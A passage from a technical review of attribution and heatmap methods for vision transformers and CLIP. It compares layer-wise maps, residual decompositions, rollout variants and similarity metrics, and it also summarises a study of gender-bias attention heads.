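To see which layers contributed most, they averaged each layer's map inside the outlined objects in photos from the PASCAL VOC dataset. They then rescaled the averages so that each model's strongest layer had a value of 1 and its weakest 0. They compared three ViT-L/14 models with the same architecture and training objective but different training data. The last of the 24 layers was strongest in OpenAI's model and the one trained on LAION-400M, while layer 23 was strongest in MetaCLIP. The middle layers were more prominent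 in the LAION-400M model than in the other two.

Such a profile can differ between models even if they form the concept "dog" at the same depth. The average covers only positions inside the object, so a layer whose map is bright everywhere ranks above a layer whose fainter map fits the dog exactly. Gradient size also depends on how large a layer's values are, whatever they represent. Because of the rescaling, each model's weakest layer gets a value of 0, though it may still carry a signal.

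The class "person" was an exception, with a stronger signal in the middle layers across all the model sizes and training sets that Bousselham and colleagues examined. They suggest that people are so common in the training data that the models learn to recognise them early. That is plausible, but we can't separate the effect of frequency from other differences between people and classes such as bicycles or sheep by looking at a single class. If frequency were the cause, other common classes should also peak earlier than rare ones.

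### Using the prompt's vector at layer 3

LeGrad's score for layer 3 of 12 is meaningful only if the direction that represents "dog" at the end of the encoder represents something similar at layer 3.

One reason to expect some agreement is that residual connections keep whatever layer 3 adds in the sum at layer 12, along the same direction. Bousselham and colleagues call the intermediate scores "proto-decision" signals and argue that scoring each layer separately isolates its contribution before later layers transform it. Using every layer's own tokens also improved the removal test result from 20.0 to 15.2, which suggests that at least some intermediate scores carry useful information.

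But that improvement could come entirely from layers in the second half of the stack. Later layers apply learned transformations to the tokens, so layer 3 can encode evidence for a dog in any direction those transformations can use. It might encode a pointed ear along a direction unrelated to t, which layer 10 could then map to a direction that matches t. The score s^3 would then miss evidence that the encoder used.

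LeGrad would still produce a map in that case. If the gradients at layer 3 were random numbers around zero, the ReLU would remove the negative half and leave a positive average at every position. Rescaling would then turn those averages into a vivid picture. So we can't tell from a formless map at layer 3 whether the encoder has no information about the dog or stores it in a form the prompt's vector doesn't match. The small ViT-B/16 did best in the removal test with few layers, possibly because its early maps mostly added noise.

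Even at layer 12 of 12, s^l differs from CLIP's own score because LeGrad averages [CLS] with the patch tokens. In SigLIP, the mismatch is limited to the earlier layers, and the last intermediate score agrees with the model's own because LeGrad applies the pooling step to the tokens that step was trained on.

One could test the maps by using s^l as a classifier at each layer. If s^3 were higher for "dog" than for "cat" on photos of dogs no more often than chance, there would be little reason to think the "dog" map at layer 3 was about dogs. One could also replace t with the vector of an unrelated prompt. If the map hardly changed, it would reflect the layer's general activity rather than the prompt.

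### Splitting the final vector by layer

The decomposition avoids this problem because it never scores an intermediate token as if the encoder had ended there. It starts from the finished image vector v and uses the residual connections to write it as a sum:

v = P[Z^0]_CLS + Σ_l P[attention^l]_CLS + Σ_l P[MLP^l]_CLS

Each term is what one part of one layer added to [CLS], projected into the space that images and texts share. CLIP normalises [CLS] before the projection, so Gandelsman and colleagues record the scale that the normalisation used for the image, fold it into P and divide the leftover constant equally among the terms. Summing the attention terms for each patch over all heads and layers gives the direct-contribution map for the whole encoder.

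To find out which terms matter, they used mean ablation. It replaces a term with its average over the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, so the term keeps its typical value but no longer carries information about the particular image. If classification accuracy falls, the term's variation between images was useful. Replacing all the MLP terms at once had a modest effect:

| Model | Original accuracy | MLP terms replaced by their averages |
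|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 74.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0% | 76.3% |

Replacing the attention terms cumulatively, starting from the first layer, sharply reduced accuracy only when the replacement reached the last four layers (layers 21 to 24 in ViT-L/14).

Within those layers, the TextSpan algorithm labels each head with short descriptions. It starts with 3,498 candidate sentences that Gandelsman and colleagues generated with ChatGPT, and finds the one whose embedding gives the direction along which the head's output varies most between images. It then removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining candidates, and repeats the search. When the researchers kept only 60 of these directions per head and replaced everything else in the image vector with averages, ViT-L/14 still classified 72.8% of the images correctly.

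Some heads had a clear theme. In layer 23 of 24, one head had descriptions of colours and another had letters, while a head in layer 24 had numbers of objects. Many other heads had no obvious theme. Gandelsman and colleagues used the themes in a test on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes water birds and land birds onto backgrounds that often mislead a classifier. They replaced the contributions of the heads associated with places with their averages. This raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%, compared with 57.7% for the best of five random choices of ten heads.

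The result shows that a head in layer 23 of 24 in ViT-L/14 writes colour information into the image vector. The patch tokens that the head reads may have carried this information since layer 2, so the result doesn't establish that the model forms "red" in layer 23.

### Bias and concept maps from the same decomposition

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) used the decomposition to look for heads that link occupations to gender. They worked with a ViT-L/14 model and 25,416 photos of people in 42 occupations. For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contribution over the photos and compared the average with text vectors for the occupation and for terms such as "woman" and "man".

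This led them to four heads, two in layer 22 of 24 and one each in layers 23 and 24. Mean-ablating all four lowered the association between gender and predicted occupation from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised accuracy slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%. Ablating random heads from the same layers left the association at 0.381 on average.

Most of the change came from the head in layer 24. Before the ablation, the model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. Replacing this one head's contribution reduced the figure for women to 60.9% and raised the share of women correctly labelled as doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%. Ablating all four heads also lowered the model's accuracy on nurses by 5.4 points. The same search for age bias found three heads, but ablating them changed almost nothing.

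Yasser and colleagues chose the thresholds for selecting heads by trying 2,400 combinations and keeping the one that reduced the association most without lowering accuracy. They did no such search for the random heads, which gives the selected heads an advantage in the comparison. The fall of 0.019 is still about nine times the random control's standard deviation, so the search alone probably doesn't explain it.

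The study looked for bias only in layers 21 to 24 and changed only what heads write directly into the image vector. It acknowledges that this method can miss earlier heads that pass demographic information forward. The results support the claim that a head in the last layer, 24, writes gender-related information into CLIP's output, but they provide little evidence about which layer first distinguished women from men.

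Kazmierczak and colleagues applied the decomposition to concept bottleneck models, which first score an image for named concepts such as "tail" or "beak" and then predict a class from those scores. They found that CLIP's score for a concept often doesn't depend on whether the concept is visible. For one set of bird photos, the average score was 15.58 when the part was present and 15.61 when it was absent.

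Their method, CHILI, tries to separate evidence on the object from evidence in its surroundings. It takes the direct-contribution map of every head in every layer and smooths it with a median filter, which removes isolated bright spots of the kind that global tokens cause. It then gives each head a weight

w = average of (1 − e^(−α · IoU))

where IoU is the overlap between the head's map and a hand-drawn mask of the concept, α is a constant, and the average runs over a set of training images. The share w of each map counts as the object part and the rest as context.

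Weighting the heads this way raised mIoU on the ImageNet outlines from 57.1% to 60.2%. It also made concept scores better at detecting whether a part was visible. On ImageNet, the area under the detection curve, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.495 to 0.596, which is still weak.

Because CHILI chooses its weights for overlap with human masks, its better localisation is expected and doesn't show that its maps are more faithful. When Kazmierczak and colleagues used only the object part, classification accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.6% to 72.8%, which suggests that the classifier used some of the context. They note that their decomposition leaves out the influence of earlier layers on later ones.

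### Direct and indirect effects

Because of that influence, a layer can be indispensable and still have an almost empty direct-contribution map. A layer's total effect is the change in the final score when the layer is disabled while the encoder runs. This total is the sum of the layer's direct and indirect effects.

Suppose layer 3 of 12 adds 0.05 to the "dog" score directly. It also writes the outlines of ears into the patch tokens, and layer 11 uses those outlines to add 2 to the score. Removing layer 3's term from the sum after the encoder has run lowers the score by 0.05. Disabling layer 3 during the run also removes the outlines that layer 11 uses, so the score falls by 2.05.

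Gandelsman and colleagues measured the first kind of change. They replaced the early layers' terms after the late layers had already processed intact tokens. The early layers could therefore still do essential work, and the researchers name indirect effects as a limitation of their analysis. Mean ablation would also miss a layer that wrote the same large vector for every image, because replacing a constant with its average changes nothing.

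Measuring the total effect requires a change inside the running encoder. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this one head at a time in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*. They multiplied a head's attention weights on the patch tokens by 0.1 and rescaled the weights to sum to one, which moved most of the attention to [CLS]. Every later layer then processed the altered tokens. They measured how well Chinese-CLIP, a CLIP model trained on Chinese captions, found the right image for a caption. With its 12-layer encoder intact, its mean recall was 79.9%.

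Disabling one head in layer 12, the last layer, lowered recall to 76.2%, the largest drop from any single head. But disabling one head in layer 4 lowered it to 77.2%, and one in layer 9 lowered it to 76.6%. Seven of the 12 heads in the last layer each lowered recall by more than a point when disabled, compared with only four of the 132 heads in the other eleven layers, in layers 3, 4, 6 and 9. The late layers therefore have the most heads with a large effect, as the decomposition would suggest, but a few early heads matter nearly as much as the most important late ones.

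These figures don't directly test the decomposition, because the models and tasks differ. Redirecting attention to [CLS] can also produce tokens unlike those later layers were trained on, so some of the damage may come from the disruption itself. A small effect is also ambiguous, since another head may compensate for the loss.

Some heads made retrieval worse: disabling one in layer 12 raised recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. Lin and colleagues then searched for sets of heads whose removal improved retrieval, and the best sets contained about 30% to 40% of all heads. In the English-language CLIP models, these dispensable heads were most common in the shallow and deep layers and rarest in the middle layers, even though the middle layers' direct contributions vary too little between images to affect accuracy much. In Chinese-CLIP, the dispensable heads were spread more evenly.

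LeGrad doesn't measure indirect effects either, since its score for layer 6 of 12 leaves out the later layers. That score can be high because it includes everything in the patch tokens that resembles the prompt, whether or not that content reaches [CLS]. The decomposition includes only what layer 6 adds to [CLS], so the two maps for that layer can differ and both be correct.

Neither map could establish that the model needs layer 6 to recognise dogs. Establishing this would take an intervention like the one by Lin and colleagues, with separate results for each concept. Their recall figures average over captions on many subjects, so they show that a head in layer 4 of 12 matters for matching images with captions, but not which concepts depend on it.

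## Starting later, skipping and summing layers

LeGrad averages the maps from all of an encoder's layers. Other methods multiply matrices from one layer to the next, or add up maps that start at different depths. Several of them leave out the early layers because this improves their scores. The improvement could mean that early layers contribute little, or that the method itself makes errors at those layers.

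### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout for text models. Rollout estimates how much of each token at a given depth came from each input token. Let T_i be the attention weights of layer i, counting from zero, averaged over the heads, with one row for each receiving token. The calculation starts from the identity matrix I, since each token at first contains only itself, and updates a running matrix R at every layer:

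R_0 = I

R_(i+1) = (0.5 I + 0.5 T_i) R_i

The 0.5 I stands for the residual connection.

Suppose an encoder had only [CLS] and one patch token. In the first layer, [CLS] gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the patch 0.4, while the patch gives [CLS] 0.2 and itself 0.8. In the second layer, these weights are 0.2 and 0.8 for [CLS], and 0.4 and 0.6 for the patch. Averaging the second layer's [CLS] row with the identity gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the share of [CLS] that comes from the patch is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. The full result is:

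| Token | From [CLS], after one layer | From the patch, after one layer | From [CLS], after two layers | From the patch, after two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Patch | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

In a real encoder, the map is the [CLS] row of the final matrix without its first entry. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) points out that rollout assumes tokens mix linearly in proportion to the attention weights. Rollout ignores the values, the MLPs and the normalisation steps, and its map is the same for every prompt.

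The two rows in the example also become more alike, with first entries that differ by 0.70 after one layer and by 0.28 after two. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. When it is close to zero, all the rows are nearly identical, so rollout gives nearly the same map for [CLS] as for any patch. The rows grew more alike with depth in the transformers they trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements, and the same algebra applies to vision encoders. Biccari and colleagues stress that such convergence alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything. A rollout map that becomes smoother between layers 2 and 10 of 12 may therefore reflect repeated averaging rather than the formation of a concept.

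### Gradient weighting and vanishing maps

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, proposed the method that this report calls CheferCAM and other papers call GenAtt or GAME. It keeps rollout's multiplication but weights each attention weight by its gradient. If A is a head's attention matrix and y the target score, the two steps for a vision encoder are

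T_i = average over heads of ReLU( A × ∂y/∂A )

R_(i+1) = R_i + T_i R_i

where the product inside the ReLU goes entry by entry. An attention weight of 0.4 adds 0.2 if its gradient is 0.5, and nothing if its gradient is −0.5. The map for "dog" can therefore differ from the map for "frisbee".

Multiplying through many layers can also shrink the values. Each row of plain rollout sums to one, so the map can blur but can't vanish, whereas variants that drop this normalisation can lose the map entirely. If a route keeps a tenth of its value at each layer, only 10⁻¹² of it is left after 12 layers.

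In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) observed this with methods from language research that replace the attention weights with richer estimates of what each token received. One, ALTI, gave almost entirely blank maps on a 12-layer vision transformer and scored worse than a random ordering of the patches. They traced the failure to ReLU steps in its layer-by-layer matrices. ALTI was competitive on a larger model, EVA Large. Another method, GlobEnc, worked on the smaller model but had the same problem on EVA Large. CheferCAM's maps did not vanish on any model they tried, probably because its update adds to R_i instead of replacing half of it.

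### PLUS and SkipPLUS

Mehri and colleagues replaced the multiplication with a sum. Take any attribution method A, and let f_l be the part of the model from layer l to the output. Counting layers from one, with L layers in total, their two formulas are

PLUS = Σ A(f_l, Z^(l−1)), for l = 1 to L

SkipPLUS = Σ A(f_l, Z^(l−1)), for l = ⌈L/2⌉ + 1 to L

where Z^(l−1) stands for the tokens entering layer l. Each term is a final-score map, whereas LeGrad averages intermediate-score maps. In a 12-layer encoder, PLUS adds 12 maps. The first follows the tokens' influence through all 12 layers and the last through only one. SkipPLUS adds the maps for layers 7 to 12.

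A simple choice for A is input × gradient, which multiplies each number in a token by its gradient and adds up the products. A token with values 2 and −1 and gradients 0.3 and 0.1 gets a score of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. PLUS repeats this at every layer for the token at the same grid position.

One reason for the change was that DecompX produced noisy maps when Mehri and colleagues started it at the first layer. DecompX splits each token into the parts that came from each starting token and carries the split through the network. Starting at a later layer helped a lot, but the best starting layer was hard to choose in advance. Summing over many starting layers avoids that choice.

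The experiments used three classifiers. Two classified ImageNet photos, the 24-layer EVA Large with 14-pixel patches and a ViT-Base with 8-pixel patches. The third, a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, was trained to tell normal from abnormal bone X-rays in the MURA dataset. The test data were 5,000 ImageNet photos, 2,000 X-rays and, for localisation, another 5,000 photos with outlined objects.

### What insertion and deletion reward

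A deletion test removes patches from the highest-rated down and averages the model's accuracy, or its confidence in the correct class, over the steps. Suppose accuracy is 80% on intact images and falls to 40%, 20% and 10% when a quarter, half and three quarters of the patches are gone. The average over the four points is 37.5%. If removing patches in random order gives 80%, 78%, 70% and 50%, the average is 69.5%. The map's average is lower, so the patches it rates highest matter more than most. An insertion test adds patches in the same order, so a high average is better.

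How a patch is removed also matters. Painting it black barely changes a patch that was already dark, and can add shapes the model never saw in training. Mehri and colleagues instead left the removed tokens out of the input and kept the position vectors of the remaining tokens.

They found that methods that did well on insertion tended to do worse on deletion, while good deletion scores went with good localisation. Even the random order scored high on insertion, because vision transformers still perform well when random parts of the image are missing, but it did badly on deletion.

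Redundancy among the patches may explain this. To get a good insertion score, a map only has to rank enough varied patches near the top for the model to recognise the dog, and a scattered sample is often enough. To get a good deletion score, it has to rank all the patches that could identify the dog near the top, which favours a compact bright area covering the whole animal.

The trade-off also appeared when Mehri and colleagues dropped the early layers from the sum one by one, so the best number of layers to skip depends partly on the test. The first and middle layers stood out as starting points. DecompX with SkipPLUS had the best overall results, and another method beat it only on insertion with EVA Large. But PLUS, which sums every layer, also improved DecompX, so including the early maps did not ruin the result.

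### Equal weights for every layer

PLUS adds the maps without rescaling them, so layers with larger values count for more. LayerCAM, a method for convolutional networks, normalises each layer's map before adding it, because early layers tend to have smaller values. Suppose the map at layer 2 of 12 peaks at 0.01 and the map at layer 10 peaks at 1. Layer 2 would have almost no effect on a plain sum, but after normalisation the two layers would count about equally.

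Mehri and colleagues reject normalising layer maps before summing them in vision transformers. If the early maps are mostly noise, normalising them amplifies the noise to a level comparable with the clearer late maps. Their evidence, noisy DecompX maps and some preliminary measurements, supports the plain sum as a practical choice. The plain sum happened to give the noisy maps less weight, but the size of a layer's values does not measure how reliable its map is.

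### One layer, eight layers or a chosen starting point

Grad-ECLIP, by Zhao and colleagues, tests the same choice on CLIP itself. Its map for one layer is

H_i = ReLU( Σ_c w_c λ_i v_ic )

where v_ic is channel c of patch i's value. The weight w_c is the gradient of the image-text score with respect to channel c of what attention adds to [CLS]. CLIP's own attention weights would be the obvious choice for λ_i, but they are so concentrated on a few patches that Zhao and colleagues instead rescaled the raw query-key products to run from 0 to 1. They also ran the attention with a single head instead of 12 when making the maps, so the maps describe a slightly altered version of CLIP.

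Their test removes or inserts 0.5% of the pixels at a time for 100 steps and subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. These are the results for ViT-B/16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, using top-1 accuracy and the correct class as the prompt:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 |
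| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 |
| CheferCAM | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |

A random order would probably get a negative difference here, so zero is not chance level. The test stops at half the image, which means deletion always leaves at least half the pixels and insertion never shows more than half.

Grad-ECLIP normally uses only layer 12 of 12. Zhao and colleagues also combined the maps of the last 2, 4, 8, 10 and 12 layers and measured how well CLIP matched captions to the altered photos from the COCO dataset:

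| Layers combined | Deletion | Insertion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 only | 0.125 | 0.158 | 0.033 |
| 11–12 | 0.128 | 0.155 | 0.027 |
| 9–12 | 0.162 | 0.118 | −0.044 |
| 5–12 | 0.232 | 0.048 | −0.183 |
| 3–12 | 0.212 | 0.072 | −0.141 |
| 1–12 | 0.216 | 0.070 | −0.146 |

They attribute the decline to lower layers containing less meaning and more noise. That fits the first four rows, but adding layers 3 and 4 improved the result, and all 12 layers did better than the last eight. The noise therefore doesn't simply increase towards the input. In CLIP's text encoder, the same formula worked best with eight layers, where the difference was 0.030, compared with −0.006 for the last layer alone.

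The formula itself understates the contribution of early layers. At each layer, it counts only what [CLS] takes from the patches, so it omits the information that early layers move between patch tokens.

BiCAM, the method in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, uses nearly the same ingredients, multiplying values, gradients and attention weights. It keeps negative values, so its maps also show evidence against a class. By default it sums layers 5 to 12 of 12. The paper tested other ranges on photos from PASCAL VOC with an ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier:

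| Layers summed | Overlap with outlined objects (IoU) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 12 only | 0.149 | 0.350 |
| 9–12 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| 5–12 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| 1–12 | 0.284 | 0.475 |

The paper attributes the lower overlap with all 12 layers to noise from the early ones. But faithfulness, measured by removing patches, was highest with all 12, though only 0.012 higher than with layers 5 to 12. The faithfulness result does not suggest that the early maps are worthless, and choosing the last eight layers favoured localisation over faithfulness.

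Using the last layer alone gave the best result for Grad-ECLIP and the worst for BiCAM. The two studies differ in the model, the task and the way they weight attention, so it is hard to say which difference explains the opposite results. The number of layers that works best for one attribution method doesn't show how many layers of a vision encoder are useful. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (2025) treats the starting layer as a setting to tune, and its method starts a third of the way through the layers in both 12-layer and 24-layer models.

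Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, automated this choice. Their method multiplies attention weights by their gradients, gives more weight to heads with larger gradients, and adds up the layers from a starting point m* to the end. It picks the m* with the best insertion or deletion score on a validation set. They compared the maps with those of five other methods on five image collections, using the correlation between a map's values and the model's actual response to changes in the image:

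| Dataset | FocusViT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Dogs | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.156 | 0.015 |
| Pets | 0.064 | 0.024 |

FocusViT had the highest correlation on every dataset, but even its best result is weak, since a perfect correlation would be 1. Ali and colleagues don't report which m* the procedure chose or how the method scores without skipping. The gains could come from the gradients, the weighting of heads or the switch from multiplying to adding, so they are not evidence about early layers.

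### Do noisy early maps mean that early layers don't matter?

A layer left out of the sum is still part of the model. On a 12-layer encoder, SkipPLUS shows how the score depends on the tokens entering layers 7 to 12, and layers 1 to 6 produce the tokens that enter layer 7. Even if those first six layers did all the processing needed to recognise a dog, SkipPLUS could still give an excellent map, because the tokens would already contain the result.

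Insertion and deletion tests change patches of the input image. The tokens entering layer 1 are those patches, before any mixing, so an accurate map of their influence should score very well. At layer 10, a token also contains information from other patches, so its position is a less exact guide to what the test removes. If a map traced back to layer 1 scores worse than one from layer 10, the likely cause is an error in the tracing, which has to pass through nine more layers.

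Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, identified two such errors in methods that multiply a token by its gradient. One comes from layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of the numbers in a token. Doubling every number therefore hardly changes the normalised version, so the products of value and gradient add up to almost zero, although the token's content passes through. The other comes from multiplication, as in attention, where a token affects both the weights and the values they multiply. For a simple product such as x × x, the gradient is 2x, so input × gradient gives 2x², twice the actual output. Many layers in a row can compound both errors.

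Their correction treats the attention weights, the divisor in layer normalisation and similar terms in the MLP as constants during the backward pass, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. They tested it on seven models fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photos, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP. In the table, "all-layer sum" means FullGrad+, which applies PLUS to input × gradient and adds the contributions of the network's bias terms. Higher is better in every column.

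| Method and model | Deletion, standard | Deletion, corrected | Localisation, standard | Localisation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, average of seven | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| All-layer sum, average of seven | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |
| All-layer sum, CLIP | 37.6 | 61.1 | 38.5 | 71.5 |
| All-layer sum, SigLIP | 43.6 | 73.5 | 37.7 | 51.7 |

A random map averaged 25.4 on deletion and 38.3 on localisation, so the standard input × gradient map, traced all the way from the input, was barely better than chance at finding objects. The correction raised this map's scores by about 15 points without skipping any layers, and raised the all-layer sum's scores by about 24. Much of the noise in these maps therefore came from the backward calculation, mainly from layer normalisation. In a separate test on EVA2-S, leaving only layer normalisation uncorrected lowered the deletion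 score from 71.7 to 49.9.

*DAVE* (2026) describes a related problem in pixel-level maps, where turning patches into tokens and routing attention both leave regular patterns unrelated to the object.

The correction holds the attention weights constant, so a map can't show that a patch mattered because it redirected attention to another patch. It also didn't always improve scores on both tests. For DeiT3-H, it raised the deletion score of a summed Grad-CAM from 44.5 to 48.7 but lowered its localisation score from 60.3 to 46.7. The corrected map from the input alone still scored well below the corrected sum over all layers, so including later starting points helps. This could be because some tracing errors remain, or because the evidence for a class is easier to locate in later tokens. Comparing corrected sums over all 12 layers with corrected sums over layers 7 to 12 would separate the effect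 of skipping early layers from the effect of these errors.

Evidence that doesn't involve maps also suggests that earlier layers are useful. In *Beyond the final layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers that could draw on every layer of a frozen vision transformer, and found that information useful for the tasks was spread across the network, not just in the last layers. A new classifier can use information that the original model ignores, so this doesn't prove that the model's own score depends on it. Lin and colleagues found that retrieval got worse when they disabled a single head in layer 4 of 12, which is more direct evidence that an early layer can matter, even if its map is noise.

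## Comparing an early map with a late one

Methods such as SkipPLUS merge maps from several depths into one picture. To look for the depth at which a concept forms, a researcher has to keep the maps separate and measure how they differ. The map type, the prompt and the tensor can each change a heatmap within a single layer, so everything except the layer has to stay fixed:

1. Choose one image, one prompt and one score, such as CLIP's image-text score for "a photo of a dog".
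2. Choose one map type (final-score, intermediate-score or direct-contribution) and one tensor within the layer.
3. Compute the map at every layer and save the raw values, including negative ones, before any rescaling.
4. Put all the maps on the same grid.
5. Compare them with at least two measures that ignore different things.
6. Repeat the comparison on many images.

Comparing two layers is not enough, because the trend may reverse between them. In *VIGOR*, attention maps located the evidence best between the middle and the end of the stack and much worse near the final layers, so comparing only the first and last layers could have missed most of the improvement.

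ViT-B/16 has the same grid size at every layer, but in convolutional networks the grid shrinks with depth. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) used grids of 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 in *Visual-TCAV*, a method for mapping concepts in convolutional networks. They shrank the object masks to fit each grid instead of enlarging the maps, so that enlargement errors wouldn't affect the scores.

### What each measure ignores

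| Measure | Calculation | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Rank the patches in each map and correlate the ranks | The size of the values, and the distance between patches |
| Overlap of top patches | Share of the k brightest patches that both maps have in common | All other patches, and the order within the top k |
| Share of mass in a mask | Sum of the values inside the object's outline, divided by the sum of all values | Where inside or outside the outline the values lie |
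| Subtraction | Late value minus early value at each patch | Whether the two maps use the same units |

A rank correlation weights every patch equally. If the dog covers 30 of 196 patches, the order of the 166 background patches strongly affects the result, even if their values are all close to zero. The result also depends on whether the values keep their sign. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) computed rank correlations both ways. Without the sign, a patch that counts against "dog" at layer 2 of 12 and equally strongly for it at layer 10 appears unchanged.

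*The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) combined top-patch overlap with two kinds of correlation, which covers both the strongest patches and the rest of the map. But none of these measures takes account of distance, so a bright spot that moves to the neighbouring patch lowers them as much as one that crosses the whole image. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) compared eight measures on maps that predict where people look, and only the earth mover's distance included how far the values had moved. It treats one map as piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to shift them into the shape of the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance.

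Their results also show that a similarity score needs a baseline. One measure scales both maps to sum to one and adds up the smaller of the two values at each position, so identical maps score 1. Against a map of where 39 people had looked, a uniform map scored 0.33. A blob in the centre scored 0.45, higher than the 0.38 for a single observer's gaze. Two attribution maps can therefore look similar just because photographers put objects in the middle. One baseline for comparing layers 2 and 10 is the score between the layer 2 map of one photo and the layer 10 map of another.

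For the share of mass in a mask, the baseline is the share of the image that the object covers. This measure rewards a map with a single bright pixel on the dog as much as one that covers the whole animal. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, another method for mapping concepts, therefore proposed a measure called normalised region accuracy (NRA). It computes the overlap with the outline at many cut-offs, takes the area under that curve, and places it between the areas for a random map and a perfect one:

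NRA = (area − random area) / (perfect area − random area)

The two measures can rank methods differently. On ImageNet photos with the ResNet18 network, CE-FAM scored higher than the older method CLIP-Dissect on share of mass (0.528 to 0.504) but lower on NRA (0.492 to 0.563).

Noise can make two maps look different when nothing else has changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* for structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small regions. Among maps whose covariance isn't negative, a random map with zero covariance gets the lowest expected score, and they argue that several other measures have the same flaw. This matters for early layers because their gradients tend to be noisier. A simple check is to add faint noise to the photo and recompute the map at the same layer.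 If the original map from layer 2 of 12 has a correlation of only 0.3 with the recomputed one, a correlation of 0.25 with the map from layer 10 is little evidence of a change in the model.

High similarity is also ambiguous, because two layers can have similar maps even if the model does something quite different between them. When Binder and colleagues replaced the later layers of a trained network with random ones, its maps still highlighted many of the same structures, such as a golf ball and the flagstick. The early layers barely responded to the grass or the surface of a lake, so no later layer could make much use of those areas.

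### How rescaling hides differences in strength

Most software rescales each map separately before displaying it:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If a faint map and a strong map have the same pattern, this min-max scaling makes them identical, so subtracting one from the other gives zero everywhere.

De Santis and colleagues measured how misleading it can be to min-max scale the map for each image separately. They trained a network on photos that each contained a letter in a coloured square, then made concept maps for the letter C in photos with and without it. Min-max scaling located the C about as well as their own scaling when it was present. When it was absent, min-max scaling made weak background responses look like a detection, giving maps with an average brightness of 0.44, compared with 0.003 for theirs.

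Their scaling uses fixed limits. The upper limit is a typical high value in example images that contain the concept, and the lower limit is a typical high value in images that don't. Values below the lower limit become 0, and values above the upper limit become 1. The same method could help compare layers if each layer had its own limits, set from a shared group of photos. A brightness of 0.5 would then mean halfway between the limit for photos without a dog and the limit for photos with one, at both layer 2 and layer 10 of 12.

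Min-max scaling is also sensitive to outliers. If the patches on the dog have a value of 1, one background patch, perhaps a global token, has 20, and all other patches have 0, the dog has a brightness of 0.05 after scaling and almost disappears. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that outliers can make a scaled map uninformative because all the other values look about equally important. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) caps the largest values at the 99th percentile before scaling, which affects about two patches in a 196-patch grid.

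*Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) used alternatives that take all the values into account, such as dividing by their sum or standard deviation. These are less sensitive to a single extreme patch, but they also remove differences in strength. For instance, dividing each map by its sum gives every layer a total of 1. Researchers who want to compare strength need to report the raw totals alongside the scaled maps.

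### Comparisons in convolutional networks

Visual-TCAV and CE-FAM both compare concepts across layers, mainly in convolutional networks. To map "striped" with Visual-TCAV, De Santis and colleagues collect images of stripes and a set of random images. At a chosen layer, they subtract the average activations for the random images from those for the stripes, and average over positions. This gives each channel i a weight p_i, which is large if the channel responds to stripes. The concept map is the weighted sum of the channels F_i, with negative totals set to zero:

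concept map = ReLU( Σ_i p_i F_i )

The map shows where the layer responds to stripes, but not whether that response affects the score for the class "zebra". To measure the effect, the method uses integrated gradients. It raises the layer's activations from zero to their actual values in 300 small steps, averages the gradient of the class score over the steps, and multiplies it by the activations. The results add up to the difference between the actual class score and the score with that layer set to zero. The method then keeps the positive values, rescales their total, and takes the part that falls on the concept's channels and positions as the concept's attribution.

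De Santis and colleagues applied the method to the last seven convolutional layers they selected in each of three ImageNet networks. In one photo, the earlier layers barely detected the concept "car". Attributions generally rose with depth and were usually highest in the last layer, but "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes mattered more for "golf ball" at an earlier layer, depending on the network.

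The rise is consistent with concepts forming late, but an early layer could also hold the same information spread over many channels, which a single weight per channel would capture poorly. For the class with the largest score difference, the rescaled total is 1 at every layer, so a rising attribution means a larger share of the evidence lies in channels linked to the concept. De Santis and colleagues relate the rise to earlier findings that channels close to the output respond more selectively to particular classes.

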